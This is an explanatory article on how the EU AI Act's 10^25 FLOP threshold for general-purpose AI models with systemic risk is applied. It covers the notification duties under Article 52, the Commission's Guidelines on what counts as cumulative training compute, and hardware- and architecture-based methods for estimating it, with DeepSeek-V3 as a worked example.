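# What counts toward cumulative training compute under the EU AI Act's systemic-risk rules

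## What does the 10^25 threshold measure?

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its fifth chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which other companies can build into their own products. The large language models behind chatbots are the usual example. The Act applies stricter rules to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, a class meant for models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. Capability is hard to establish in advance, so lawmakers tied the class to a figure that developers can calculate themselves. A model is presumed to have such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, unless its provider shows otherwise.

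A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. The Act uses FLOP to measure the amount of computation done. "FLOP per second" measures a chip's speed, which does not affect the legal total, because the same training takes the same number of operations on a slow machine as on a fast one.

The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025, "the Guidelines") describes a language model with a billion parameters that took 370,000 hours of chip time on H100 processors. The Commission converts this to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At the same pace, 10^25 FLOP would take roughly 5.7 million hours of chip time, or 24 days on 10,000 chips.

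### Training and the work it takes

A general-purpose AI model today is almost always a neural network, which uses a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, to compute an output from data. Training sets those numbers. In a forward pass, the computer runs an example through the network. For a language model, the example is a stretch of text cut into short pieces called tokens, and the network predicts which token comes next. The computer compares the prediction with the real text, then works back from the error in a backward pass to calculate how each weight should change. A parameter update then changes the weights. Developers repeat this cycle over trillions of tokens, and the multiplications and additions in the two passes account for nearly all of the FLOP.

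The European Commission describes the large pre-training run as the foundational run that builds the model's general capabilities from a large amount of data. Smaller experimental runs may precede it. Post-training is whatever the developer does afterwards to improve or specialise the model. It includes fine-tuning on a smaller set of chosen examples and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of the model's answers determine which behaviour training strengthens.

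Developers also use compute (computing work) outside these two phases. They use models to generate training data, called synthetic data, and run evaluations, trial runs and experiments that never become products. A legal threshold on the compute "used for training" therefore needs a rule for which of this work counts toward the total.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

The legislators gave their reasons in recital 111, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page reproduces it in full. The legislators reason that systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities, but that the full range of a model's capabilities may become clearer only after it has reached the market or people have begun to use it. Compute is known earlier. They call the cumulative amount of computation "one of the relevant approximations for model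 capabilities", based on the state of the art when the Act entered into force.

The European Commission makes a more practical argument in the Guidelines, where it defends a separate and much lower threshold. It treats 10^23 FLOP, together with the ability to generate language, or images or video from text, as an indication that a model is general-purpose. Training compute is typically proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples, so it combines two numbers that can each mislead on their own. In the annex's examples, a language model with 600 million parameters took more compute than one with 3.8 billion, because the smaller model was trained on 36 trillion tokens and the larger on only 3.3 trillion. The smaller took about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP and the larger about 7.5 × 10^22.

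The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. It gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech, which passes the 10^23 mark but is not general-purpose. Compute can also understate a model's capabilities, because better algorithms extract more capability from the same number of operations. Recital 111 therefore describes the 10^25 figure as an initial threshold, which the Commission should adjust over time and supplement with benchmarks.

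In April 2025 the AI Office, the Commission department that implements these rules, considered benchmarks, which might seem a more direct measure than compute. Its working paper for public comment, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, judged benchmarks still too immature to decide reliably whether a model is general-purpose, and called compute the best metric currently available "for legal certainty". This is mainly an argument about administration. A developer can calculate its compute before training begins, and a regulator can check the calculation, but both would struggle to agree on a capability score for a model that does not yet exist. The official texts claim rather little about how closely 10^25 FLOP tracks dangerous or advanced capability.

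### Article 51, paragraph by paragraph

Article 51 contains the classification rule. The European Commission's *Article 51* page shows the text from the consolidated Act of 27 July 2026 and labels passages that the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, added or changed. Article 51 has no such label, so the threshold and the power to amend it remain as originally adopted.

Paragraph 1 sets out two ways for a model to fall into the stricter class. Under point (a), a model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, evaluated with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". Article 3(64) defines capabilities as high-impact if they match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models. This standard rises as the best models improve, and the Commission expressly declines in the Guidelines to treat it as a fixed level.

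Under point (b), the Commission can decide that a model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those in point (a). It may do so on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel, a body of independent experts. Annex XIII lists the criteria, and recital 111 mentions several of them, including the size and quality of the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can access.

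Under paragraph 2, a model "shall be presumed to have high impact capabilities" when the cumulative amount of computation used for its training is greater than 10^25 FLOP. This presumption takes the place of proof under point (a), and the classification follows from the presumed capabilities, so compute is not a third route into the class. Recital 111 combines these two steps into a presumption that the model has systemic risks, but the article is more exact. The difference matters in practice because the provider (the person or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name) can contest the presumption with evidence that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission places the burden of producing that evidence on the provider.

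Paragraph 2 also creates a presumption only for models above 10^25 FLOP, so a lower total does not prove that a model lacks high-impact capabilities. In its questions and answers on the Guidelines, the European Commission describes designation under point (b) as a way to cover models that may pose systemic risks without meeting the compute threshold.

Paragraph 3 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds, and to supplement the benchmarks and indicators, when this is necessary for them to reflect the state of the art. It gives algorithmic improvements and increased hardware efficiency as examples of relevant developments. The Commission makes these changes through a delegated act, a binding measure it adopts under powers the legislature has given it. The verb is "shall", but the words "when necessary" leave the Commission considerable room to judge when it must act.

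Providers of general-purpose AI models have documentation, transparency and copyright duties. If a model is classified as having systemic risk, its provider must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

### What recital 111 adds

Article 51(2) refers to the "cumulative amount of computation" without defining it. Under Recital 111, which comes closest to a definition, the total includes compute spent on "activities and methods" if they are "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". The recital names three examples after the words "such as": fine-tuning, pre-training and the generation of synthetic data.

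Each part of this wording affects the count. "Activities and methods" covers more than a training run. "Intended to enhance" makes purpose a criterion, which leaves little room to count work that only measures a finished model. "Prior to deployment" sets a time limit, although the recital does not define deployment. "Such as" shows that the three examples are not a complete list.

Synthetic data generation is the clearest example. When a developer has one model generate text for training another, the computer performs only forward passes, and neither model's weights change during generation. The legislators still included this compute in the total, so the cumulative amount has covered more than the training loop from the start.

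The Court of Justice of the European Union has long treated recitals as aids to interpretation, which can explain what an article means but are not binding and cannot override its terms. Recital 111 stays within that limit because it explains "cumulative", a word that Article 51(2) uses but the Act does not define. A provider who wanted to count only pre-training would have to argue that the word covers less than the legislators said it did. That would be hard to argue, though this is an inference and applies only to the three activities the recital names. For other activities, the recital provides a principle but leaves its application open.

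### The standing of the Guidelines

The Commission published the Guidelines on 18 July 2025, in part to explain how the threshold applies. They do not bind providers, and the Commission acknowledges in them that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A provider may therefore adopt a different reading of "cumulative" and defend it in court, where the Court could accept the provider's reading, the Commission's, or neither.

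The Guidelines carry practical weight because the Commission, which wrote them, is also the sole enforcer of the obligations for general-purpose AI models. It has committed to basing its enforcement on the Guidelines' interpretation, subject to a case-by-case assessment. The obligations began to apply on 2 August 2025. The Commission's powers to enforce them, including with fines, followed on 2 August 2026, according to its policy page, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Providers can therefore use the Guidelines to tell how the Commission will count compute, and now risk fines for departing from the Guidelines.

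The Commission has also reserved the right to amend or withdraw the Guidelines in light of practical experience, technological change or rulings of the Court. Formally, it approved only the content of a draft in July 2025. Twelve days later, *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), published by the AI Act tracking website artificialintelligenceact.eu, said that formal adoption would follow translation into all EU languages. The Commission's publication page now offers the Guidelines in all 24 languages, still dated 18 July 2025.

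### Two definitions of training compute

In section A.1 of the annex to the Guidelines, "What should be estimated?", the European Commission gives the term "training compute" two meanings, depending on the class of the model.

For a general-purpose AI model without systemic risk, training compute is the total compute "directly contributing to parameter updates in the model". This is essentially the training loop, meaning the forward and backward passes that lead to changes in the weights. The 10^23 FLOP criterion uses this narrower count.

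The Commission counts the cumulative amount of compute used to train a model both when the model has systemic risk and "for the purpose of assessing whether" it does. A developer checking whether a model exceeds 10^25 FLOP must therefore use this wider count from the outset. Without the quoted wording, the rule would be circular, because the developer would need to know the model's class to choose the count and would need the count to determine the class.

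Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP on the passes that update a model's weights and another 2 × 10^24 FLOP to generate private synthetic data for it. The model's training compute is 9 × 10^24 FLOP under the narrow definition but 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP under the cumulative one, so the presumption applies under the cumulative definition. A developer who reused the narrow figure from the 10^23 test would conclude that the model was below the 10^25 threshold, which is wrong in the Commission's view.

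### The general rule

The European Commission's general rule, in Annex A.1, is that providers should account for "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities" in the cumulative amount. The Commission considers a complete list unworkable because training methods vary widely and change quickly. The words "will contribute" matter because a provider has to make its first estimate before the large pre-training run starts, when most of the compute has not yet been used.

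Directly after the rule, the Commission adds that the total includes "in particular" any compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. The same phrase defines training compute for ordinary models, so the cumulative amount includes everything in that narrower count. It also includes other compute, such as forward passes that generate private synthetic data and the earlier training of a model whose weights the developer merges into a new one. Neither has to update the new model's parameters, but both help determine what it can do.

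The general rule also differs slightly from Recital 111, which it interprets. The recital's test depends on what a developer intended an activity to achieve, while the rule's test depends on whether the compute contributed. The results are usually the same, but they can differ when a developer uses compute to try to improve a model and the attempt fails. In that case, the Commission's wording suggests a smaller total than a literal reading of the recital might. The Guidelines do not discuss this difference.

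The Commission also does not apply the rule to everything it could cover. Annex A.1 lists examples of compute that providers need not include, such as model evaluations, research that helps only through the lessons people draw from it, and the training of a parent model in distillation, where one model learns from the outputs of another. Evaluations fall outside the rule because they add nothing to capability. The exclusion of parent models is harder to explain that way, because their training plainly helps shape what the student model learns. The better reading, again an inference, is that some items on the list apply the general rule while others are exceptions to it.

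### How the approach changed after April 2025

The Commission had first proposed a different test. In its April 2025 consultation paper, the AI Office quoted the same sentence of recital 111 but read it narrowly. It counted only activities that a developer carries out as part of training the model, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, and activities that feed directly into training, such as synthetic data generation.

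The paper also excluded two things from the total. The first was activities before the large pre-training run. The AI Office listed research and development, prototyping and testing, smaller test runs, and hyperparameter tuning, which is the search for good training settings such as the size of each weight change. The second was techniques that improve a model only when people use it, such as scaffolding, which is software around a model that helps it plan or use tools.

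In April, whether compute counted depended on where the activity stood in relation to the training process. Under the final general rule in July, it depended on whether the compute contributed to the model's capabilities, and Annex A.1 no longer used the start of the large pre-training run as a cut-off. Research compute (compute that goes into experiments, trial runs and abandoned models instead of the released one) is still largely excluded, but now because it improves the model only through what people learn from it. Annex A.1 mentions neither hyperparameter tuning nor scaffolding, so a provider who wants to exclude them has to argue from the general rule and the listed examples, whereas the April paper settled the point by naming them.

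The July test appears wider, since compute can contribute to a model's capabilities without being part of its training or feeding directly into it. The change doesn't affect the core of the total, because pre-training, fine-tuning and private synthetic data count under either version. In April 2025 the AI Office observed that pre-training made up the vast majority of cumulative compute for the most advanced models. While that holds, a dispute over the remaining compute will decide the classification only of models already close to 10^25 FLOP. As developers move more of their compute into synthetic data and post-training, the choice of test affects more models.

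## When must a developer notify the Commission, and what must it report?

A developer must notify the European Commission if its model has exceeded 10^25 FLOP or will exceed it. The Commission's *Article 52* page shows the current rule, which the Digital Omnibus left unchanged. Under paragraph 1, the provider must give notice "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after its model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. For a planned training run, the provider almost always knows this before the model meets the condition. Two weeks is the outer limit, so on a plain reading a provider that already has its figures can't simply wait until the fourteenth day.

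Article 52(1) refers to high-impact capabilities and does not mention compute, so read literally it also covers a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP whose capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The European Commission takes a narrower view in the footnotes to the Guidelines. Until it adopts a delegated act, a developer must notify it only after reaching the compute threshold or making a large enough modification to someone else's model that already has high-impact capabilities. In the Commission's view, a developer below the threshold therefore does not have to notify, although the Commission can still designate its model.

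### Why the estimate comes before training

According to Recital 112 of the Act, providers can know before training ends whether a general-purpose model will meet the threshold, because training one "takes considerable planning which includes the upfront allocation of compute resources". The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the recital in its online guide to the Act.

Under the European Commission's Guidelines, developers should estimate their cumulative training compute before the large pre-training run starts, because they plan and allocate compute before then. If the estimate meets the threshold, they must notify the Commission within the time limit.

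A provider whose estimate is below the threshold should still closely monitor its actual and expected compute during training and throughout the model's lifecycle, including its own further development of the model after release. It must notify the Commission once it knows that the total has reached or will reach the threshold.

### One developer's timeline

Suppose a developer wants to release a language model in the EU in November 2027. On 11 January its board approves a budget for chips and electricity. The engineers have not yet chosen the model's size or the amount of training data, and they think total training compute could be between 6 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer knows the model might cross the threshold, but not that it will, so the two-week notification period has probably not begun.

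On 1 March, after a series of small trial runs, the engineers settle the design. They expect to use 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP in total, with 8.0 × 10^24 for pre-training and 1.0 × 10^24 for private synthetic data and post-training. The developer records the estimate and its assumptions, sends no notice because the total is below the threshold, and starts the large run on 15 March. If the estimate had been 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, the developer would have had to notify the Commission by 15 March at the latest. The Guidelines allow a 30% error, so the true total behind the 9.0 × 10^24 estimate could still exceed the threshold, and the developer has good reason to keep its count up to date.

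On 10 May the company decides to extend the run by 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, which raises the expected total to 1.2 × 10^25. Training has used 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP so far, less than half the threshold, but the company now knows that the model will cross it and must notify the Commission by 24 May.

The running total passes 10^25 FLOP in late July, months before the release. From then on, the model is classified as having systemic risk, and the developer has the corresponding duties. Article 52 does not require a second notice at this point.

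### What the notice contains

The notice must include the information needed to show that the model meets the requirement, or will meet it. For a model that crosses the compute threshold, the European Commission asks in the Guidelines for the estimated compute in FLOP, to two significant figures, and an explanation of how the provider estimated it, including any approximations made where the provider lacked precise information. The developer in the example would report 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and explain its calculation. Providers submit the notice to the AI Office through the online platform EU SEND, according to the European Commission.

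The Commission says that the notice should cover these items "in particular", so it can expect more, but the Guidelines do not ask developers to break the total down into pre-training, synthetic data and post-training. The total is also a poor guide to how much compute a developer uses for research, since most of that compute is not counted.

Outside experts advising the Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, wanted a fuller notice. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) recommended that providers report the number and type of chips for each phase of training, the share of the chips' capacity they expect to use, and the shortest and longest planned durations. It also recommended that they report the assumptions behind the estimate, such as the model's design and dataset size, and a schedule with milestones. The study does not represent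 the Commission's position, but the European Commission (2025) says the wider expert project behind it informed the Guidelines.

The extra detail would let the regulator check the figure. Erben and colleagues proposed that providers make two estimates, one from the hardware and one from the model's parameters, so that the AI Office could compare them. The comparison would expose a gross understatement, but it would be much less useful near the threshold because, as they acknowledge, the two methods can differ by up to a factor of two. The Guidelines instead let providers choose a single method. If the description leaves doubts, the Commission can use its separate power to request information.

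### When does a developer "know"?

Erben and colleagues divide a model's development into stages at which the developer becomes steadily more certain of the final total:

- **Infrastructure planning**, 3 to 12 months before training, when the developer knows how much compute it could use but is very uncertain how much it will use.
- **Architectural design**, 1 to 3 months before training, when it has a rough number of parameters and amount of data.
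- **Scaling experiments**, 2 to 6 weeks before training, when small runs help it predict how a larger one will behave.
- **Resource commitment**, from a few days to 2 weeks before training, when it has fixed the configuration and committed the chips.
- **Start of training**, when it can measure compute directly.
- **Completion**, typically 2 to 6 months later, when it knows the total.

The study recommends notification at the resource commitment stage, when the estimate is reliable but the developer has not yet used most of the compute. This gives regulators little time to prepare, and the study is inconsistent about how much. Its summary says that developers would typically be certain enough one to three weeks before pre-training, but it also recommends notice when they finalise their compute allocation, "typically 3-4 weeks" before training. In the example, the developer settled its design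 two weeks before the run, which fits the first range but not the second.

Erben and colleagues propose adding a more detailed submission after training and another once the model is final, because an early notice can provide little information about the risks of a model that does not yet exist. The Guidelines contain no such sequence of notices, although the AI Office encourages providers to cooperate with it informally during training.

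The study's main criticism concerns how certain a provider must be before the two-week period starts. It calls this standard "reasonable certainty", a phrase that does not appear in Article 52, and asks regulators to define it clearly. The European Commission's Guidelines only partly do so. Under them, a provider may have to notify before training is complete if it can "reasonably foresee" that the model is "reasonably likely" to meet the requirement, but they give no probability or other measure of what is reasonably likely.

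The Commission's wording also appears to require less certainty than Article 52, which refers to what "becomes known". Suppose that in January the developer in the example had estimated a 60% chance of crossing the threshold. It could argue under Article 52 that it did not know the model would cross, while the Commission could reply under the Guidelines that crossing was already reasonably likely. The estimate the Commission expects before pre-training narrows the dispute by setting a latest date for working out a figure, but it does not settle whether an earlier forecast already required a notice.

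That date is less useful if a developer updates its model continuously and never starts a separate large run. Erben and colleagues suggest tying notice in this case to when the developer commits to a training programme that it expects to exceed the threshold within a defined period. For such developers, the Guidelines provide only the general duty to monitor compute.

### Contesting the classification

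Under Article 52(2), a provider may argue when it notifies the Commission that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. Under the European Commission's Guidelines, the provider can either dispute the presumption by arguing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, or concede that the model is as capable and argue that it still presents no systemic risk.

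A provider that disputes the presumption bears the burden of evidence, and the Commission wants it to submit whatever information is available about the model's achieved or expected capabilities, including benchmark results. Because most providers will notify before training ends, these results can be forecasts, such as extrapolations from scaling analyses of smaller models. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe features such as the model's design, its training data and the tools it is likely to use. Erben and colleagues warned that providers may find it difficult to make their case before the model exists, and suggested comparisons with existing models.

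The Commission applies a demanding standard of proof, asking whether the arguments are substantiated well enough to be "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. It compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification and considers how far its compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A provider should therefore have a better chance of rebutting the presumption for a model just above the threshold than for one at ten times that level, and that chance should improve as the leading models advance. Erben and colleagues thought that the threshold already captured older models that probably posed no systemic risk, and recommended raising it to 10^26 FLOP. While the threshold stays at 10^25, the provider of such a model must make its case individually.

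If a provider concedes that its model is among the most capable, it can't use existing or planned safeguards to get the model out of the systemic-risk class. The Commission reasons that the model still poses systemic risks, which the provider must continue to assess and mitigate. The provider can count the same safeguards towards its duty to mitigate those risks under Article 55. If safeguards could take a model out of the class, the provider would no longer have a duty under that article to maintain them.

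Before rejecting a provider's arguments, the Commission must send a draft decision, hear the provider and give it access to the file, subject to confidentiality. It must give reasons for its final decision either way. Article 52 sets no deadline for that decision. The provider's duties apply from the time the model meets the condition and continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end only when the provider learns of the decision.

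Suppose the developer in the example contests the classification in its May notice and the Commission accepts its arguments in early September. The developer would still have had the duties from late July, when the total passed 10^25 FLOP, until September. After the acceptance, it would have to notify the Commission again if the facts changed substantially or if it became known that the Commission had relied on substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. The Commission could then reverse its decision. It could still designate the model under Annex XIII.

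### What happens if a developer does not notify?

If the Commission learns of a model with systemic risk that its provider has not reported, it can designate the model itself. Under the Commission's Guidelines, the provider's duties then apply from the moment the model met the condition, not from the date of the designation. If the Commission instead designates a model under the Annex XIII criteria, the duties apply only from when the provider learns of the decision, and after six months the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

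The Commission can also fine a provider for failing to notify. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's note *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher for companies with turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

The Commission first has to find out about an unreported model. Erben and colleagues suggest looking for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, obtaining usage data from cloud companies, and protecting whistleblowers. They doubt that the Act lets regulators demand the cloud data. In August 2026, the Commission announced a tool that lets people who work with providers securely report possible violations (*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

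In the Guidelines, the Commission said it expected the first notices within two weeks of 2 August 2025 from providers that had trained a model with systemic risk for later release, were training one or planned to. Providers that had placed models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission could make decisions under Article 52, including designations, from the start. Since 2 August 2026, when its enforcement powers took effect, it has also been able to fine providers, request information, evaluate models and order a provider to reduce risks or recall a model.

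The Commission has revealed little about how providers have used the procedure. In an answer on its AI Act Service Desk, it says that the AI Office has received information from providers since 2025 and has discussed their risk assessments and safeguards with them. It calls these "technical compliance dialogues" a first tool of choice and plans to use its formal powers where the dialogues are not sufficient. Neither this answer nor the August announcement names a model that a provider has notified or that the Commission has designated. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets, but neither text mentions such a list.

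*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported that researchers and civil-society groups had urged the Commission to use its new powers with resolve. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the appeal, expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years and wanted the AI Office to focus on the few providers with the most capable models. A Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 staff, with 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in AI safety. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts for enforcement, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

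## How is training compute estimated?

The compute figure a provider gives the European Commission is an estimate, even after training ends. Drivers, compilers and chip instructions affect how many operations the hardware performs, as Erben and colleagues point out, so developers calculate the total from quantities that are easier to observe. The Commission describes two ways to do this in section A.2 of the annex to its Guidelines. A provider can start from its chips and how long they ran, or from the size of the model and the amount of training data. It may also use any other method that is accurate enough, or different methods for different parts of the total.

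### The hardware-based method

The hardware formula is C = N × L × H × U, where C is the training compute in FLOP and:

- **N** is the number of chips.
- **L** is how long they ran, in seconds.
- **H** is the peak theoretical performance of one chip, in FLOP per second.
- **U** is the average utilisation, meaning the share of that peak the chips achieved while they ran.

If a provider uses several types of chip, it averages their peak performance, weighted by the number of each type. With 6,000 chips that peak at 1,000 trillion FLOP per second and 2,000 that peak at 300 trillion, the average, H, is 825 trillion FLOP per second. If the number of chips changes during training, the provider applies the formula to each period separately and adds the results.

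Providers can get N, L and H from records and data sheets, but utilisation (U) is harder to establish. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or for other calculations to finish. Erben and colleagues put typical utilisation in language model training between 20% and 60%, so a provider that had to guess could be wrong by a factor of three. The Commission assumes 50% in the annex's examples. A tool that monitors how much of the time a chip is busy does not measure U, because a busy chip can still run far below its peak.

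Developers usually work out utilisation from training speed. They multiply the number of tokens processed per second by the number of operations the model needs for each token, then divide by the peak performance of the chips. The number of operations per token depends on the model's architecture, so the two methods are not fully independent.

### The architecture-based method

The architecture-based method counts the operations directly. The provider multiplies the number of full passes made during training (a forward pass and a backward pass together) by the number of operations in each. For some large language models of the dense type, which use every parameter for every token, the European Commission gives a shortcut:

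C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the total number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A token counts each time the model trains on it. In one of the annex's examples, a developer trained a model on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion.

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token, counting both passes. In the forward pass, the computer multiplies an incoming value by each parameter and adds the product to a running sum, which takes 2 operations. The backward pass takes 4, because the computer does two calculations of that size at every layer. It works out how the error depends on the layer's inputs, so that it can pass the error back to the previous layer, and how the error depends on the layer's weights, so that it can change them. Training a model with a billion parameters therefore takes about 6 billion FLOP per token. Parameters that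 the developer freezes need only 4 operations, because the computer does not calculate changes to them. Generating text, including synthetic training data, needs only the forward pass, so it takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token.

The shortcut leaves out some of the compute. Transformers, the design behind almost all large language models, use a mechanism called attention to compare each token with the others in its context, the stretch of text the model processes at once. These comparisons add no parameters, so the shortcut misses them, and they take more compute as the context grows. For Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from Meta, Erben and colleagues found that the shortcut gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% below the 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation. Meta used very long texts for only about 5% of the training, and the gap would have been larger if it had used them for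 more.

The Commission limits the shortcut to "large" models to try to exclude cases where attention's compute matters. In a footnote, it treats a model as large if its parameter count is far more than a twelfth of its context length in tokens. Read literally, this excludes almost no models, since a twelfth of even a 1.2-million-token context is only 100,000.

The footnote probably contains an error. A standard transformer layer has about 12d² parameters, where d is its width (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token). The forward pass takes about 24d² operations per token for those parameters, plus an average of about 2dn for attention over a context of n tokens. Attention therefore adds a fraction n/(12d) to the compute, which is small if the *width* is much larger than one twelfth of the context. For a model with a width of 8,000, attention adds about 4% at a context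 of 4,000 tokens but more than doubles the compute at 131,000. A provider that trains mainly on long texts should use the detailed calculation, even if the footnote appears to allow otherwise.

### DeepSeek-V3, worked both ways

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has published enough about its DeepSeek-V3 model to try both methods. The model's technical report (DeepSeek, 2024) gives 671 billion total parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and 14.8 trillion tokens of pre-training data. The model is a mixture of experts, which means that many of its layers contain a large number of small sub-networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes 256 experts, of which each token goes to 8, plus one that every token uses.

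The calculation uses only the active parameters, because the unused experts perform no operations on a token. This gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is about a third of the threshold. Counting all 671 billion parameters would wrongly give about 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, or six times the threshold.

This is why the Commission can state the shortcut in terms of "total" parameters only for dense models, where the total and active counts are the same. It gives no version for mixtures of experts, but its general formula, the number of passes multiplied by the operations in each, still applies to them. Under that formula, a provider should count active parameters. This is an inference from the Guidelines, but Erben and colleagues recommend it explicitly.

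The hardware-based method can use DeepSeek's reported 2.664 million chip-hours of pre-training on 2,048 H800 chips. N is therefore 2,048 and L is about 4.7 million seconds, or 54 days. Zhao and colleagues' figures for speed and utilisation imply a peak of about 989 trillion FLOP per second per chip, the value the Commission also uses for the H100. At full speed throughout, the cluster would have performed about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Utilisation of about 35% reduces this to 3.3 × 10^24, which agrees with the shortcut.

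| Method | Main assumption | Pre-training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × P × D | 37 billion active parameters | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 6 × P × D, misapplied | All 671 billion parameters | 6.0 × 10^25 |
| Detailed count | 250 billion operations per token | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| Hardware | 35% utilisation | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Hardware | 39% utilisation, as measured | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| Hardware | 50% utilisation, as in the annex's examples | 4.7 × 10^24 |

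Zhao and colleagues measured a utilisation of 39% rather than 35%, mainly because they counted more operations per token. They counted about 250 billion, whereas 6 × 37 billion gives only 222 billion and leaves out attention. Multiplying their figure by 14.8 trillion tokens gives 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which matches the hardware estimate at 39% utilisation. This match is not independent evidence, because they calculated the utilisation from the same operations per token. For the same run, they also report a utilisation of 44%, which includes attention to later tokens that a language model ignores. Using that figure would raise the hardware estimate to 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

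The training time is a better check on the reported figures. In tests on 2,048 chips, the model trained on 273 billion tokens a day. At that speed, training on 14.8 trillion tokens would take 54 days, which matches the reported chip hours.

The shortcut can be less accurate for other mixtures of experts. DeepSeek-V2, DeepSeek-V3's predecessor, has 21 billion active parameters, so the shortcut gives 126 billion operations per token. Zhao and colleagues count 155 billion, or 23% more. The figures above for DeepSeek-V3 cover only pre-training. Context extension and post-training took another 124,000 chip hours, less than 5% of the pre-training time.

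### Numerical precision

Computers can store a floating-point number in 32, 16 or 8 bits. Using fewer bits makes the number less precise, but halving them typically doubles the operations a chip can perform per second. The European Commission wants all operations counted equally, whatever their precision. A developer that switches from 16 to 8 bits may train its model in half the time, but the FLOP total stays the same.

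The rule makes sense if precision has little effect on how capable a model becomes with a given number of operations. Erben and colleagues say that a model trained in 32 bits performs only marginally better than one trained in 16 bits with the same number of operations. Before training DeepSeek-V3 largely in 8-bit arithmetic, DeepSeek compared 8-bit and 16-bit training on two smaller models. Zhao and colleagues report that the relative loss of accuracy from using 8 bits was below 0.25%. If an 8-bit operation counted as half, a developer could nearly halve its total with almost no loss of capability.

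Precision still matters for the hardware-based method, because a chip has a different peak for each number format, and H and U must refer to the same format. Zhao and colleagues calculated their 39% utilisation against the 16-bit peak, although much of the arithmetic ran in 8 bits, where the peak is about twice as high. Combining 39% with the 8-bit peak would give 7.4 × 10^24 FLOP, double the right answer. Utilisation for the same training is about 19% when measured against the 8-bit peak.

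Counting every operation equally is harder when most of a model's arithmetic is not floating-point. Erben and colleagues discuss BitNet, a design with one-bit weights that replaces most multiplications with simpler operations. They recommend counting the operations actually performed and suggest that the factor of 6 in the shortcut formula could fall to 0.16. They derive 0.16 by comparing energy use. This method does not fit the Commission's rule, which counts each operation as one regardless of its energy use. The Guidelines do not cover arithmetic on whole numbers.

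### Recomputed activations

During the forward pass, each layer produces intermediate results, called activations, which the backward pass needs later. Storing all of them takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recompute them when the backward pass reaches that layer. The Commission lists this recomputation in Annex A.1 among the compute that providers need not include.

The exclusion of recomputation follows from the general rule that compute counts if it contributes to the model's capabilities. Recomputation reproduces numbers the computer has already calculated, so it adds nothing to those capabilities. A developer whose hardware had enough memory could skip it and end up with the same model.

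A developer that recomputes every activation repeats the whole forward pass, performing about 8 operations per parameter per token instead of 6. The shortcut assumes 6, so it leaves out the extra 2. Under the hardware-based method, recomputation is already excluded if the provider measured utilisation using only the operations the model needs. If the provider counted every operation the chips performed, the estimate can be a third too high, and a training run that should count as 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP would appear as 1.07 × 10^25, above the threshold. The Commission refers only to "GPU utilisation" and does not specify which measure it means, but a provider can rely on the exclusion to subtract the repeated work.

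### The 30% margin

The European Commission accepts an estimate if, in the provider's best judgement, it is accurate "within an overall error margin of 30% of the reported estimate". It allows this margin because precise figures may be hard to obtain, especially before training is complete. Providers must document their method, assumptions and the resulting uncertainty.

The margin is a share of the reported figure rather than the true one, so if a provider reports E, the true value can lie anywhere from 0.7E to 1.3E. The top of that range reaches the 10^25 threshold when E is about 7.7 × 10^24 (10^25 / 1.3), and the bottom reaches it when E is about 1.43 × 10^25 (10^25 / 0.7). For any estimate between these two figures, the true value could be on either side of the threshold.

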